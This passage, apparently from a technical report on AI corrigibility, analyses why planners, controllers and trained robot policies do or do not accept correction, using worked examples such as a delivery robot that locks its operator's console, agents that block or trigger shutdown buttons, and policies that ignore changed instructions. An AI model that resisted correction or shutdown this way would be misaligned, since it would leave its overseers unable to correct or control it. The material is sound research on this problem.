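A plant changes after engineers have fitted a model to it. Deposits build up in heat exchangers, catalysts lose activity and valves wear. Suppose a temperature is eight degrees too low, and the controller always makes the correction that would remove the whole error according to its model. If the real effect is r times the predicted one, then after each correction

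new error = (1 − r) × old error

With r = 1, the error disappears at once. If deposits have halved the effect of the heating, r is 0.5 and the error shrinks from eight degrees to four, then two, then one, so the controller still works, but slowly. The error can grow instead if engineers fitted the model while the exchanger was dirty and somebody then cleaned it. The real effect might then be 2.5 times the predicted one, and the temperature would go from eight degrees too low to 12 too high, then 18 too low. Real controllers make more cautious corrections, partly for this reason, but a large enough error in the model can make them swing too.

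When a controller's model is wrong, the operator can switch the controller off in seconds or narrow its limits until it has little room to act. Correcting the model takes an engineer, new measurements and sometimes deliberate disturbances to the plant. An operator under pressure will naturally choose the quick remedy, and if nobody follows it up, the controller may stay off. The off switch has then worked as a means of correction, but the slower process that should have repaired the model has failed.

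The automatic shut-off on the vessel doesn't use the MPC model, so it works equally well whether that model is accurate, out of date or switched off. This independence also makes accident records hard to interpret. If a plant with MPC runs for twenty years without a serious accident, the controller may have respected its limits throughout, or the alarms and shut-offs may have stopped its mistakes from becoming accidents. To tell which happened, an investigator would need to know how often the safeguards had acted and whether MPC was running at the time.

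## Why planners and controllers did not resist correction

Plant operators can switch off MPC in seconds, and ground controllers had a command that disabled Remote Agent. None of the accounts of those systems describes a planner or controller that acted to keep its goal or to stay switched on. People who cite them as precedents tend to credit the explicit goal input. But three features of these systems could each explain the same record:

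- Each solve uses only the current goal.
- The horizon is short, or the task soon ends.
- The model contains neither the operator nor any action that affects the operator.

The features usually occur together, so the historical record cannot separate them. A small worked example can.

### Fresh solves and short horizons

When the user in the disk example changed the goal, the planner recalculated every estimate. This explains why a new goal takes effect once it reaches the solver, but not why it can reach the solver. The system is already carrying out actions it chose under the old goal, and one of those could prevent a new goal from reaching it.

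A short horizon helps prevent interference with the operator because interference usually worsens a controller's score now and improves it only later. If a controller plans three steps ahead and the benefit comes at step ten, its calculation includes only the loss. Hudson (2025) observes in *Corrigibility Transformation* that goals which look at most one step ahead are often easy to correct but reduce performance. MPC designers recover some of that performance with the terminal cost. If the terminal cost were lower when the control panel was locked, even a three-step controller might lock it. A short horizon therefore protects the operator only if nothing else in the objective represents the later benefit.

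It is also a weak explanation for Remote Agent, whose two-day scenario left ground controllers plenty of time to step in.

### The delivery and the console

A robot has the goal of delivering a parcel, which is worth 10. There is a 50% chance that its operator will enter a different goal at a console before the robot arrives, and in that case the parcel is not delivered and the score is 0. The robot can lock the console before it sets off, which costs 1 and keeps out any new goal. The solver picks whichever option has the higher expected score in its model:

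| Model | Leave the console open | Lock the console |
|---|---|---|
| Omits the operator | 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Includes the operator | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The same solver locks the console only when its model includes the operator, because otherwise locking is wasted effort. This difference comes entirely from the model. In both rows, the goal is an explicit input and the solver starts afresh from the current goal, so neither feature is enough to keep a system correctable.

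The solver will lock the console only if the model includes both a chance that the operator will change the goal and an action that affects that chance. If the robot has no way to lock the console or influence the operator, it sets off with an expected score of 5 because no other available plan scores higher.

The format of a classical planning problem does not include the operator. In *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems*, Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues (2022) start from a general planning model that includes events outside the planner's control, such as someone typing a new goal. Classical planning has no such events. Basic MPC similarly evaluates a plan as if the setpoint will stay the same at every step. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) say that it is straightforward to make simple agents shut down at the press of a button,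 and that the difficulty begins when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button or manipulating the people who would press it.

The example shows that a goal input does not guarantee correctability. It doesn't show how often a real system would lock a console, because that depends on the numbers and on several assumptions. The robot gains from locking only if the chance of a new goal during the task is above 10%, so a task can be safe simply because it is short. If the operator has a 2% chance of changing the goal in any given minute, the total chance is 9.6% for a five-minute delivery, and the robot leaves the console open. For a six-minute delivery the chance is 11.4%, and the robot locks the console.

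The example also assumes that the lock always works, that no rule forbids using it, and that achieving the operator's new goal scores 0. If achieving the new goal also scored 10, leaving the console open would score 10, and the robot would gain nothing by using the lock. But the solver would then be optimizing something broader than the goal it was given.

A hard constraint such as dont-disturb(console open) would rule out this action, but the robot might still drive out of radio range. Soares and colleagues similarly object to penalties for listed kinds of interference, because the system would still search for kinds the list missed. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

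Leaving the operator out of a planner's model doesn't protect the operator's equipment. A robot whose model omits the operator's console might unplug it to charge its own battery. On Perseverance, engineers dealt with this kind of risk by giving the planner no control over communications with Earth. Some robots also need people in their models, because they must predict what people will do in order to avoid pedestrians or ask someone to open a door. Engineers can then no longer count on the operator being absent from the model.

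### Paying a system to accept shutdown

Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They reduced the problem to a single shutdown button and listed five requirements for the agent's objective:

- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It gains nothing by preventing the press.
- It gains nothing by causing the press.
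- It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

Rewarding an agent for shutting down can keep it from interfering with its stop button, but only if the reward is the right size. Suppose the delivery robot gets 10 for delivering the parcel and c for obeying the stop button, and there is a 50% chance that someone presses the button. If the robot leaves the button alone, its expected reward is 5 + 0.5c. If it blocks the button, it loses 1 and gets 9, which is better when c is below 8. If it presses the button itself, it also loses 1 and gets c − 1, which is better when c is above 12. Any c between 8 and 12 works, but the range shrinks as the robot loses less by interfering. If it loses only 0.1, the range is 9.8 to 10.2. The right reward also depends on how much the robot would gain by continuing. If the parcel turns out to be worth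 50, a reward of 10 is far too low.

*Utility indifference* recalculates the reward for each action. The idea comes from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, who imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against people. The AI might respond by taking control of the detonator or the guard. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent receives its score for shutting down plus a compensation for its earlier action a:

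f(a) = E[ordinary score | no press, a] − E[shutdown score | press, a]

The agent then expects the same total whether or not someone presses the button. In the console example, leaving the console open scores 10 in both cases and locking it scores 9, so the robot leaves it open. The robot accepts correction provided the compensation exactly matches what it would otherwise earn.

The main weakness is that the agent has no incentive to keep shutdown working. Suppose the robot writes the software for a second robot, and the effort of including a stop signal lowers its score from 10 to 9.9, so it leaves the signal out. A heavy penalty for a second robot that cannot be stopped makes no difference, because the compensation rises by the same amount. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent would not accept even a slightly lower score to pass on its shutdown behaviour.

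The agent can also gain by "managing the news". Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 for heads and 0 for tails. An agent that just watches expects 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The formula uses the score from the no-press case, which is now always 10, so building the arm appears twice as good as watching.

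Soares and colleagues found no objective that met all five requirements. They add that "shut down" is hard to define for an agent halfway through constructing a building, since halting all the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby.

### Treating the off switch as evidence

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the robot a different goal, which is to do what is best for a human while being unsure what that is. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

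Suppose the parcel may be the wrong one. Delivering the right parcel is worth 10 to the human, delivering the wrong one is worth −10, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows which parcel it is but sometimes makes the wrong decision. The table gives the expected value of acting at once and of waiting:

| Robot's confidence in the parcel | Human's error rate | Act at once | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
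| 70% | 0% | 4 | 7 |
| 70% | 20% | 4 | 5 |
| 70% | 40% | 4 | 3 |
| 95% | 0% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 20% | 9 | 7.5 |

Waiting is worth more when the human is reliable, because the human stops the bad deliveries and allows the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks its action could be either good or bad. So the robot accepts correction provided it is uncertain enough and the human is reliable enough. The same tradeoff appears under their more realistic assumption that people make fewer errors when more is at stake.

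This also explains why the console robot behaved differently. In its model, the operator changed the goal with a probability of 50%, regardless of whether the delivery was a good idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot gains nothing by waiting for a human it models in this way. A classical planner also has no uncertainty about its goal. It treats "space free" as a complete statement of what the user wants, so even if it modelled the user, an interruption would give it no information about the goal.

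The main weakness appears when the robot is confident and the human is fallible, as in the last row of the table. Overriding the human is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler. But a robot that is confident and mistaken would override a competent adult for the same reason. Making robots less confident than the evidence warrants reduces their performance, especially when they have many actions to choose from. The simple game also excludes the possibility that the robot disables its off switch, learns what the human wants from another source, and then decides for itself.

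Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection to relying on uncertainty. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximize people's internal satisfaction, and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and experiment to find out, yet still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it isn't uncertain about the goal itself. The off-switch result avoids this problem by assuming that the robot already aims at what is good for the human. Hudson calls giving a robot that aim a difficult open problem in its own right.

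### Scoring actions as if the goal will stay

Hudson's *corrigibility transformation* starts from any goal that doesn't place value on its own survival. It first gives the agent a free way to refuse a new goal, so each action comes with a choice to refuse or accept. It then works as follows:

1. Estimate how well each action would serve the original goal if the agent refused all new goals.
2. Reward the agent with that estimate at once, whether it refuses or accepts, and give no weight to later rewards.
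3. Add a small bonus for accepting.

With a bonus of 0.1, the console example looks like this:

| Option | Score under the original goal | Score after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the console open, refuse new goals | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the console open, accept new goals | 5 | 10.1 |
| Lock the console, refuse new goals | 9 | 9 |
| Lock the console, accept new goals | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent loses nothing by refusing, so it has no reason to give anything up for a lock. The transformation keeps that ranking of actions, and the bonus then makes the agent prefer to accept. Hudson proves that, until someone sends an update, the agent performs as well as it would have under the original goal. The coin trick also stops working, because the estimate assumes that the agent refuses the shutdown, and the coin still lands tails half the time.

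The transformation depends on a refusal channel that the agent can use without penalty, so engineers have to build in an ability to refuse that operators hope the system will never use. Interfering with the operator's signals must also carry a penalty. If locking the console carried none, locking it and accepting would score 10.1, the same as accepting alone, and the agent might do either. An extended version covers agents that the first agent creates, but it requires a way to identify every action that creates an incorrigible agent.

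Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds. In one, an agent on its way to a target could disable tiles that sent legitimate or illegitimate shutdown commands. Only the transformed agent regularly disabled just the tiles that sent illegitimate commands. In the other, an agent picked fruit and could receive an update telling it to pick only ripe fruit. The transformed agent came closest to the intended behaviour, although an agent given a large reward for being updated also did well. Hudson says tests on language models are still needed.

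A classical planner with no operator in its model plans as if nobody will stop it or change its goal. Hudson's method and utility indifference aim to keep this behaviour when the model does include an operator. Hudson's agent scores its actions as if nobody could change its goal. Soares and colleagues prove that, before any press, their indifferent agent acts exactly as if it believed that nobody would press the button. Both methods share a drawback with the planner. A delivery robot that plans as if nobody will stop it has no reason to avoid routes where stopping would be dangerous, such as one over a railway crossing.

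### A tool that shows its plan

Another way to keep people in control is to let the system plan but not act. Karnofsky (2012), then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a review of the organization that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He used Google Maps as the model. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

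In Karnofsky's terms, both a *tool* and an *agent* calculate which action would maximize some quantity. The agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool summarizes the calculation for the user. The tool isn't instructed to maximize anything through the summary, so he saw no reason to expect deception. He thought most software already worked as a tool and that a very capable AI could too.

In the console example, a tool would display the plan "lock the console, then deliver the parcel", and the operator would presumably reject it. So a tool can give useful protection even if its model includes the operator, provided the operator reads the plan and understands what each step would do.

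In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute argued that most of the difficulty lies in this last condition. If a chess program recommends a move and the user asks why, the full answer is a search through billions of positions. If a planner says that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may have no way to check. The designer might then require plans to be understandable, but the program would have to model the user and choose its explanation by the effect it expects on them.

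In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a forum commenter, a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program reports that death is certain and imminent. The patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. The program has no actuators, but its model includes the user and its output affects what the user does. The same two conditions led the robot to lock the console.

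Karnofsky responded by proposing a fixed procedure for displaying plans and answering questions, one that doesn't optimize anything. People would inspect the plan, adjust the program until the plan looked safe, and carry it out by other means. Yudkowsky doubted that a program with an alien way of planning could inform people properly without considering how they would understand each statement. A fixed display is often good enough for a classical plan, since each step comes from a list that people wrote and a separate program can check the result. It looks much weaker for plans whose steps or reasons people cannot follow.

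Yudkowsky also pointed out that much software acts without human approval, including factory robots and the stability control in cars. MPC in a refinery does too, since it acts every minute or so and nobody could review every move. The forum post *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* quotes the writer Gwern's related prediction that tools would be less intelligent, efficient and economically valuable than more autonomous systems. If he is right, developers will be under commercial pressure to remove the human review that protects the user.

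Karnofsky had thought the distinction between tools and agents was a strong candidate for why experts seemed unconcerned about AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), he described how he came to take potential risks from advanced AI more seriously. This change of mind bears more on his view of the experts than on whether a tool is safer than an agent with the same abilities.

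### Planners that set their own goals

In all these examples, the goal comes from a person. *Goal-reasoning agents*, however, can adopt, revise and abandon goals while running. According to Cardona-Rivera and colleagues, an agent of a recent design compares what it observes with what it expected, looks for an explanation when they differ, and forms a goal to deal with the discrepancy. For example, a delivery robot that finds a fallen branch across its path might adopt the goal "path clear".

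Ordinary planners also generate subgoals, as Weld and Etzioni's softbot did when it had to back up the paper before deleting it. But a subgoal exists only as part of a plan for the user's goal, and it disappears when the user enters a different goal. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues note that this kind of subgoal isn't what researchers usually mean by goal-driven autonomy. The operator can test whether clearing the path is only a subgoal for the delivery robot by canceling the delivery. If the robot keeps clearing the path, that goal has become independent of the operator's request.

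Cardona-Rivera and colleagues looked for the smallest change to classical planning that would allow such behaviour. Their motivating case is an adventure game in which the player keeps taking on new quests. The game world is simple enough for a classical planner, but an ordinary one has no systematic way of changing its goal partway through. They therefore add a structure describing how an agent can move from one goal to another. Paredes and Ruml, whom they cite, doubt that changing goals needs a separate theory and argue that it amounts to planning at several levels of detail.

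Whichever description is right, such an agent loses part of what made the classical planner easy to correct. Each solve may still use only the current goal, but that goal may no longer be the one the operator entered. The operator can type "return to depot", and the agent may replace that goal a minute later after noticing another branch. This can happen even if the agent has no model of the operator and isn't trying to resist anyone.

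Designers can limit the loss by ranking the operator's goals above the agent's own, much as Weld and Etzioni ranked their constraints above the user's goal. Designers can also restrict the agent to goals that people have approved in advance. Remote Agent's mission manager worked roughly like this, since it chose only among goals that people had written.

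## Trained policies that take a goal as an input

A trained policy can fail to use the goal it is given, which is a simpler failure than that of a goal-reasoning agent, which can replace the operator's goal with its own. A goal-conditioned policy computes its action in one pass through a network, without a search, so whether a new goal changes its behaviour depends on what the policy learned in training.

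### Learning to reach many goals at once

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to collect more of them. Many such programs learn a *value function* V(s), which estimates the total future reward from state s. In 2015, more than twenty years after Kaelbling's early work on learning for many goals, Schaul and colleagues proposed *universal value functions*. In these, a network learns V(s, g), so a state's value also depends on the goal g. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, the aim was to exploit similarities between goals as well as between states. In an industrial plant, g can be the controller's setpoint, as in *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control* (2023).

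A program can learn a function Q(s, a, g), which estimates the total reward under goal g if the program takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. Given a goal, it picks the action with the highest Q in its current state.

A program that never reaches its goal gets no useful feedback. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a row of bits. Each action flips one bit, the goal is a particular pattern, and the reward is −1 for every step until the program reaches it. With more than 40 bits, a program that starts by flipping at random will practically never reach the pattern, so all its rewards are −1 and it learns nothing.

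Their remedy is to store each attempt a second time, as if the pattern it ended with had been the goal from the start. Suppose there are four bits, the goal is 1001, and the program flips the second, third and fourth bits:

| State | Action | Next state | Reward for goal 1001 | Reward for goal 0111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | Flip bit 2 | 0100 | −1 | −1 |
| 0100 | Flip bit 3 | 0110 | −1 | −1 |
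| 0110 | Flip bit 4 | 0111 | −1 | 0 |

The program failed to reach 1001, but it did reach 0111, so it can treat 0111 as the goal, though nobody had given it that goal, and work backwards from there. The last flip has a value of 0. The flip before it has a reward of −1 and leads to a state from which the best total is 0, so its value is −1. The first flip has a value of −1 + (−1) = −2. The program now has correct values for a shortest route to 0111.

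Changing the goal afterwards is valid because the goal affects which actions the program chooses, but not how the bits respond to them. The program that Andrychowicz and colleagues tested could handle at most 13 bits without relabelling, but handled 50 with it. Fifty bits have about 10¹⁵ patterns, far too many to try, so the network must have generalized from the patterns it was trained on to the rest. The researchers also trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects to positions given as coordinates, and the trained policies worked on a physical arm.

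These learned values resemble a classical planner's heuristic, but the network computes them using parameters fixed in training, so they may be inaccurate for a goal unlike those it was trained on.

### What is missing without a search

A trained policy is fast and needs no hand-written model, but it gives up three properties of the classical planner.

The first property that trained policies lack is soundness. Engineers have only success rates on the goals they tried, not a guarantee that holds for every goal. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot policy that could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when asked to do one and then the other. A planner with correct descriptions of both actions would have put them in order.

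A planner can also report that no plan exists, whereas a policy returns an action for every input. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene and told the policy to pick it up, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. Nonsense instructions can have worse results. When Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, gave gibberish to a policy trained on ten tasks in one simulated kitchen scene, it carried out a default task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it. Such a policy needs another component to reject unreadable instructions before it acts on them.

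The policy produces no complete plan that a person could read or a program like VAL could replay. A reviewer can watch what the policy does, or test it beforehand in situations that seem similar to those it will face.

### Why training can leave the goal unused

Many robot policies learn from demonstrations instead of rewards. Each example pairs a scene s and a goal g with the action a that a skilled operator took, and training adjusts the policy until π(s, g) is close to a.

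Suppose that each scene in the training data always comes with the same goal, which we can call h(s). For example, whenever the soup can stands at the left of the table, the instruction is "pick up the soup". Now compare the policy π(s, g) with another one:

π′(s, g) = π(s, h(s))

The second policy ignores g and infers the goal from the scene. On every training example g equals h(s), so the two policies give the same outputs and training error doesn't distinguish them. They differ only when someone gives a new instruction in a familiar scene, as an operator does when correcting a robot.

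Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, describe the same problem with probabilities. For an action a, a scene o and an instruction l,

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o)

The first factor is how likely the action is in that scene, whatever the instruction. The second is how well the instruction fits the action. If 99% of the demonstrations in a scene show reaching for the soup and 1% show reaching for the sauce, the robot will reach for the sauce only if the word "sauce" fits that action more than 99 times better than it fits reaching for the soup.

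The usual training data make it easier for a policy to learn to ignore its goal. Fang and colleagues note that people collect demonstrations for only a few of the tasks possible in a scene. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of robot training data in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique. Hindsight relabelling helps counter the problem because it pairs the same state with many goals during training. In the bit-flipping task, a network that ignored the goal would do badly from the start.

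### Do robots follow a changed instruction?

*Vision-language-action models* are policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements of a robot arm. Researchers usually test them on LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks, where the better policies succeed more than 90% of the time. Zhou and colleagues point out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, with objects moved so slightly that the change is hard to see. A policy that has memorized each scene can therefore get a very high score.

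Tests in 2025 suggested that some trained policies make little use of their instructions. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a policy called OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 81.5% of the time when they reworded the instructions, down from 97.1%. This is weak evidence of a good grasp of language, because leaving the instruction blank made almost no difference on one group of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task. Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with "xxx" and saw nearly the same movement as before.

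Fang and colleagues measured the effect of removing the instruction for OpenVLA-OFT and for two versions of π, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence. The last column is the average for all four groups of tasks with the instruction restored:

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 97.1% |
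| π0 | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% | 18.5% | 94.2% |
| π0.5 | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% | 51.7% | 96.9% |

Scores in the "Goal" column are low because those tasks all take place in one scene, so the policy can't tell from the picture which task to do. In the "Object" tasks, each target comes with its own set of other objects, so the picture is enough to identify the target.

Some attempts to make policies robust can make this harder to notice. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic one such as "do something". π0 then completed 26% of the tasks. With a steering method, it completed 62.5%, including 96% of the Object tasks. This is an improvement if the concern is garbled wording. But nobody had told the robot which object to pick up, so the same result is a problem for an operator who wants it to do something else.

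The most informative test for correctability leaves the scene alone and asks for a different task that is possible there. Fang and colleagues built 50 such tasks. The table shows how often each policy completed the task it was asked to do, and how often it completed the one it had learned in that scene:

| Policy | Task in the instruction | Task learned in that scene |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
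| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

When the researchers removed the familiar object from one set of scenes, average success on the same instructions rose from 20% to 40%, so the object had been drawing the arm away. The new tasks may also be harder, which could explain part of the low success.

These policies can also follow a changed instruction very reliably. Xie and Alanwar swapped instructions in the Goal tasks, which share a single scene and were all used in training. OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction 97% of the time in these tasks, but only 0 to 1% of the time in the Object tasks. A single policy trained on both kinds of task scored 98% on the Goal tasks and 0% on the Object tasks. The goal input therefore worked where training had made it necessary, and a test in only one kind of scene would have been misleading about the other.

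π0.5 was less consistent in the Object tasks. It completed the new task in 28% of episodes, the old one in 30% and neither in 42%. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found something that may explain the last group. They compared six policies, and three went to the scene's usual target whatever the instruction. The three π policies did respond to the new instruction, but mostly by reaching for the place where the requested object had been in training, even if something else now stood there.

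The instruction can affect π0.5's movements by helping the network find the named object in the image or by acting on the movement directly. To test these two routes, Zhang and colleagues then moved the objects and blocked each route in turn. In 200 episodes, the unmodified policy reached the moved object 29 times. It never did so with the image route blocked, and did so 64 times with the direct route blocked. So the word "butter" was helping the policy locate the butter but also directing the arm to where the butter used to be. In the original scenes, both effects direct the arm to the same place, and blocking the direct route made almost no difference, with the policy still reaching the object in 199 of 200 episodes.

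A policy doesn't always stop using a cue it can do without. Xie and Alanwar retrained a policy on the Goal tasks with a coloured square in the corner of every image, a different colour for each task, which made the instruction unnecessary. When the square and the instruction conflicted, the policy still followed the instruction 92% of the time, against 93% for a policy trained without squares. Xie and Alanwar's explanation is that the network they started from could already use instructions, so it had no remaining error from which to learn about the square. The training data determine which cues would be sufficient, but what the network already does well can determine which of them it uses, so an engineer has to test for the outcome and can't predict it from the data alone.

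### Strengthening a weak instruction

Fang and colleagues' remedy is to compute the movement twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerate the difference:

new movement = without + ω × (with − without)

If the arm would move 10 cm to the left without an instruction and 7 cm with one, then ω = 3 gives 10 + 3 × (7 − 10) = 1 cm. The method raised π0.5's success rate on the changed tasks from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separately trained network predicted the movement without an instruction. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%. The method can't do much for a policy that moves nearly the same way with and without the instruction, because there is little difference to amplify.

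Zhang and colleagues strengthen only the route through the image and suppress the direct one. This raised π0.5's success rate on tasks with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%. *LangForce* (2026) instead changes the training so that the network can't confidently infer the instruction before processing it. Both methods help, but an operator would hardly consider a robot correctable if it succeeded only about 40% of the time.

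The figures come mostly from simulation and from policies trained on a small set of scenes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that language influences the actions, and suggests that LIBERO's constrained layouts probably understate how much it would matter elsewhere. Neither passing nor failing a test that only rewords the instruction is reliable evidence of whether a policy uses language. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that two such tests disagreed, and a policy that ignored language would pass both.

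### Goal misgeneralization in agents without a goal input

Researchers had found the same ambiguity earlier in agents that had no goal input. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which it dodges enemies to collect a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, avoiding the enemies as skilfully as before. They called this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

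Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became rarer as they placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to go for the coin, although the coin had been at the right-hand end whenever the agent received a reward. The agent continued learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, without access to its score.

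The original agent's only input was the game screen, so nobody could have corrected it by entering "coin". The later robot policies show that adding a goal input doesn't by itself remove the ambiguity. But it lets engineers check for the ambiguity simply by changing the goal, keeping everything else the same and seeing what happens.

### Could someone replace the goal inside the network?

If a trained network carries out a search of its own, perhaps an engineer could find the search and give it another goal. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the name "Just Retarget the Search". It has three steps:

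1. Find the network's internal concept for the goal that people want it to have.
2. Find the part of the network that searches for ways to reach a goal.
3. Connect that part to the concept.

This would turn a trained network into something like a classical planner, which takes its goal as an input. The method assumes that the network has concepts resembling ours and that it contains a general search whose target can be changed. Wentworth acknowledges that people would still have to choose the right goal, and that the method doesn't seem robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

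Rohin Shah, whose group repeated the CoinRun experiment, doubted the second assumption. He argued that a network can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans if it can perform only 10¹⁵ operations. It might instead generate ten plans and pick the best. Most of the work would then be in generating the ten, so changing the goal used for that final choice would have little effect. Even in an A* search, he argued, the heuristic would have to be replaced along with the goal.

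Wentworth answered that a program can generate heuristics automatically by relaxing the problem, as the planner in the disk example did when it ignored deletions. A program that ignores the walls of a maze, for example, can use straight-line distance to estimate how far away any destination is. Shah replied that a network trained for one goal doesn't need such a general method, and that training would probably fill it with shortcuts for that goal. Another commenter pointed to the chess program Stockfish, whose way of judging whether a position is winning would be little help if the goal were to collect pawns.

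Wentworth and Shah came closer to agreeing when Wentworth described a network that calls the same search routine for many different subproblems. That routine would have to accept new goals, and an engineer would need to change only the outermost goal. Shah found this plausible, though he still expected real systems to be more specialized, with search in a minor role.

### Mazes and Sokoban

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried to redirect a network from Langosco's study. The network had been trained to find a piece of cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers could predict which it would do with 82.4% accuracy from three distances in the maze, such as how far the cheese was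 from the point where the routes divided. Always guessing "cheese" was 71.4% accurate. They concluded that the network had more than one goal and that its surroundings affected which one it pursued.

About halfway through the network, the researchers found that 11 of the 128 grids of numbers tracked the position of the cheese. They then changed a single number in one of those grids, out of 32,768 across all 128, to mark the cheese as being somewhere else. The network often went to that location instead of to the real cheese.

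This small edit gave only partial control over where the network went. Places far from the usual route to the top right corner were hard to reach this way, and the edit sometimes failed to draw the network to the chosen square, just as real cheese sometimes did. Editing all 11 grids slightly raised the average score for following a path to the chosen square, from 0.647 to 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also carried information about its location. The edits also left the network's tendency to head for the corner in place, whereas a classical planner given a new goal keeps nothing of the old one.

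The maze study located a goal but did not show that the network planned its route. The evidence for planning is better in Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have concentrated on a type of network called DRC, which has an internal memory and learned the game from rewards, without an attached planning program. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush and colleagues, 2025) trained simple readout functions, called probes, on the network's memory. The probes could predict where the player and the boxes would go later, and the predicted routes improved over successive steps of computation.

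*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identified parts of the network's memory that represent the tendency to move in a given direction, either soon or later. It also cites an earlier finding that showing the network the first position ten times before it moved raised its solve rate by 4.7%. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) explains that extra time lets the plan settle before the network commits to a greedy move. The network also gains time during ordinary play by "pacing", or making moves that don't advance the puzzle while its plan develops.

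So training alone can produce something like planning, which supports part of Wentworth's picture. But the aim in Sokoban is always to get the boxes onto the targets, so the network had no need to store that aim separately from its methods for achieving it. The Sokoban paper describes finding out what goal a network has, and correcting it, as a hope for later work. Someone who can read the network's plan could stop the network before a bad move, or perhaps overwrite the plan. But the plan covers only how to reach one goal from one position, and the network keeps revising it, so an operator who wanted a different goal might have to overwrite the plan at every step.

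## Planning with a learned model of the world

An engineer who wants to redirect a trained network first has to find the goal inside it. It would be simpler to keep MPC's explicit objective and optimizer and learn only the model, so that nobody has to write down how a kitchen or a street works. Researchers call such a learned model a *world model*, and LeCun's objective-driven AI is the best-known proposal for building on one.

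### Objective-driven AI

In the Harvard lecture, LeCun divides the system into these parts:

- *Perception* estimates the current state from the sensors, sometimes with the help of memory.
- The *world model* predicts the states that a sequence of imagined actions would lead to.
- The *task cost* measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal.
- The *guardrail costs* penalize unsafe states.
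- The *actor* looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost.
- The *configurator* sets up the other parts for the task at hand.

Write s(k) for the predicted state k steps ahead, a(k) for an action and M for the world model. The actor's problem is then

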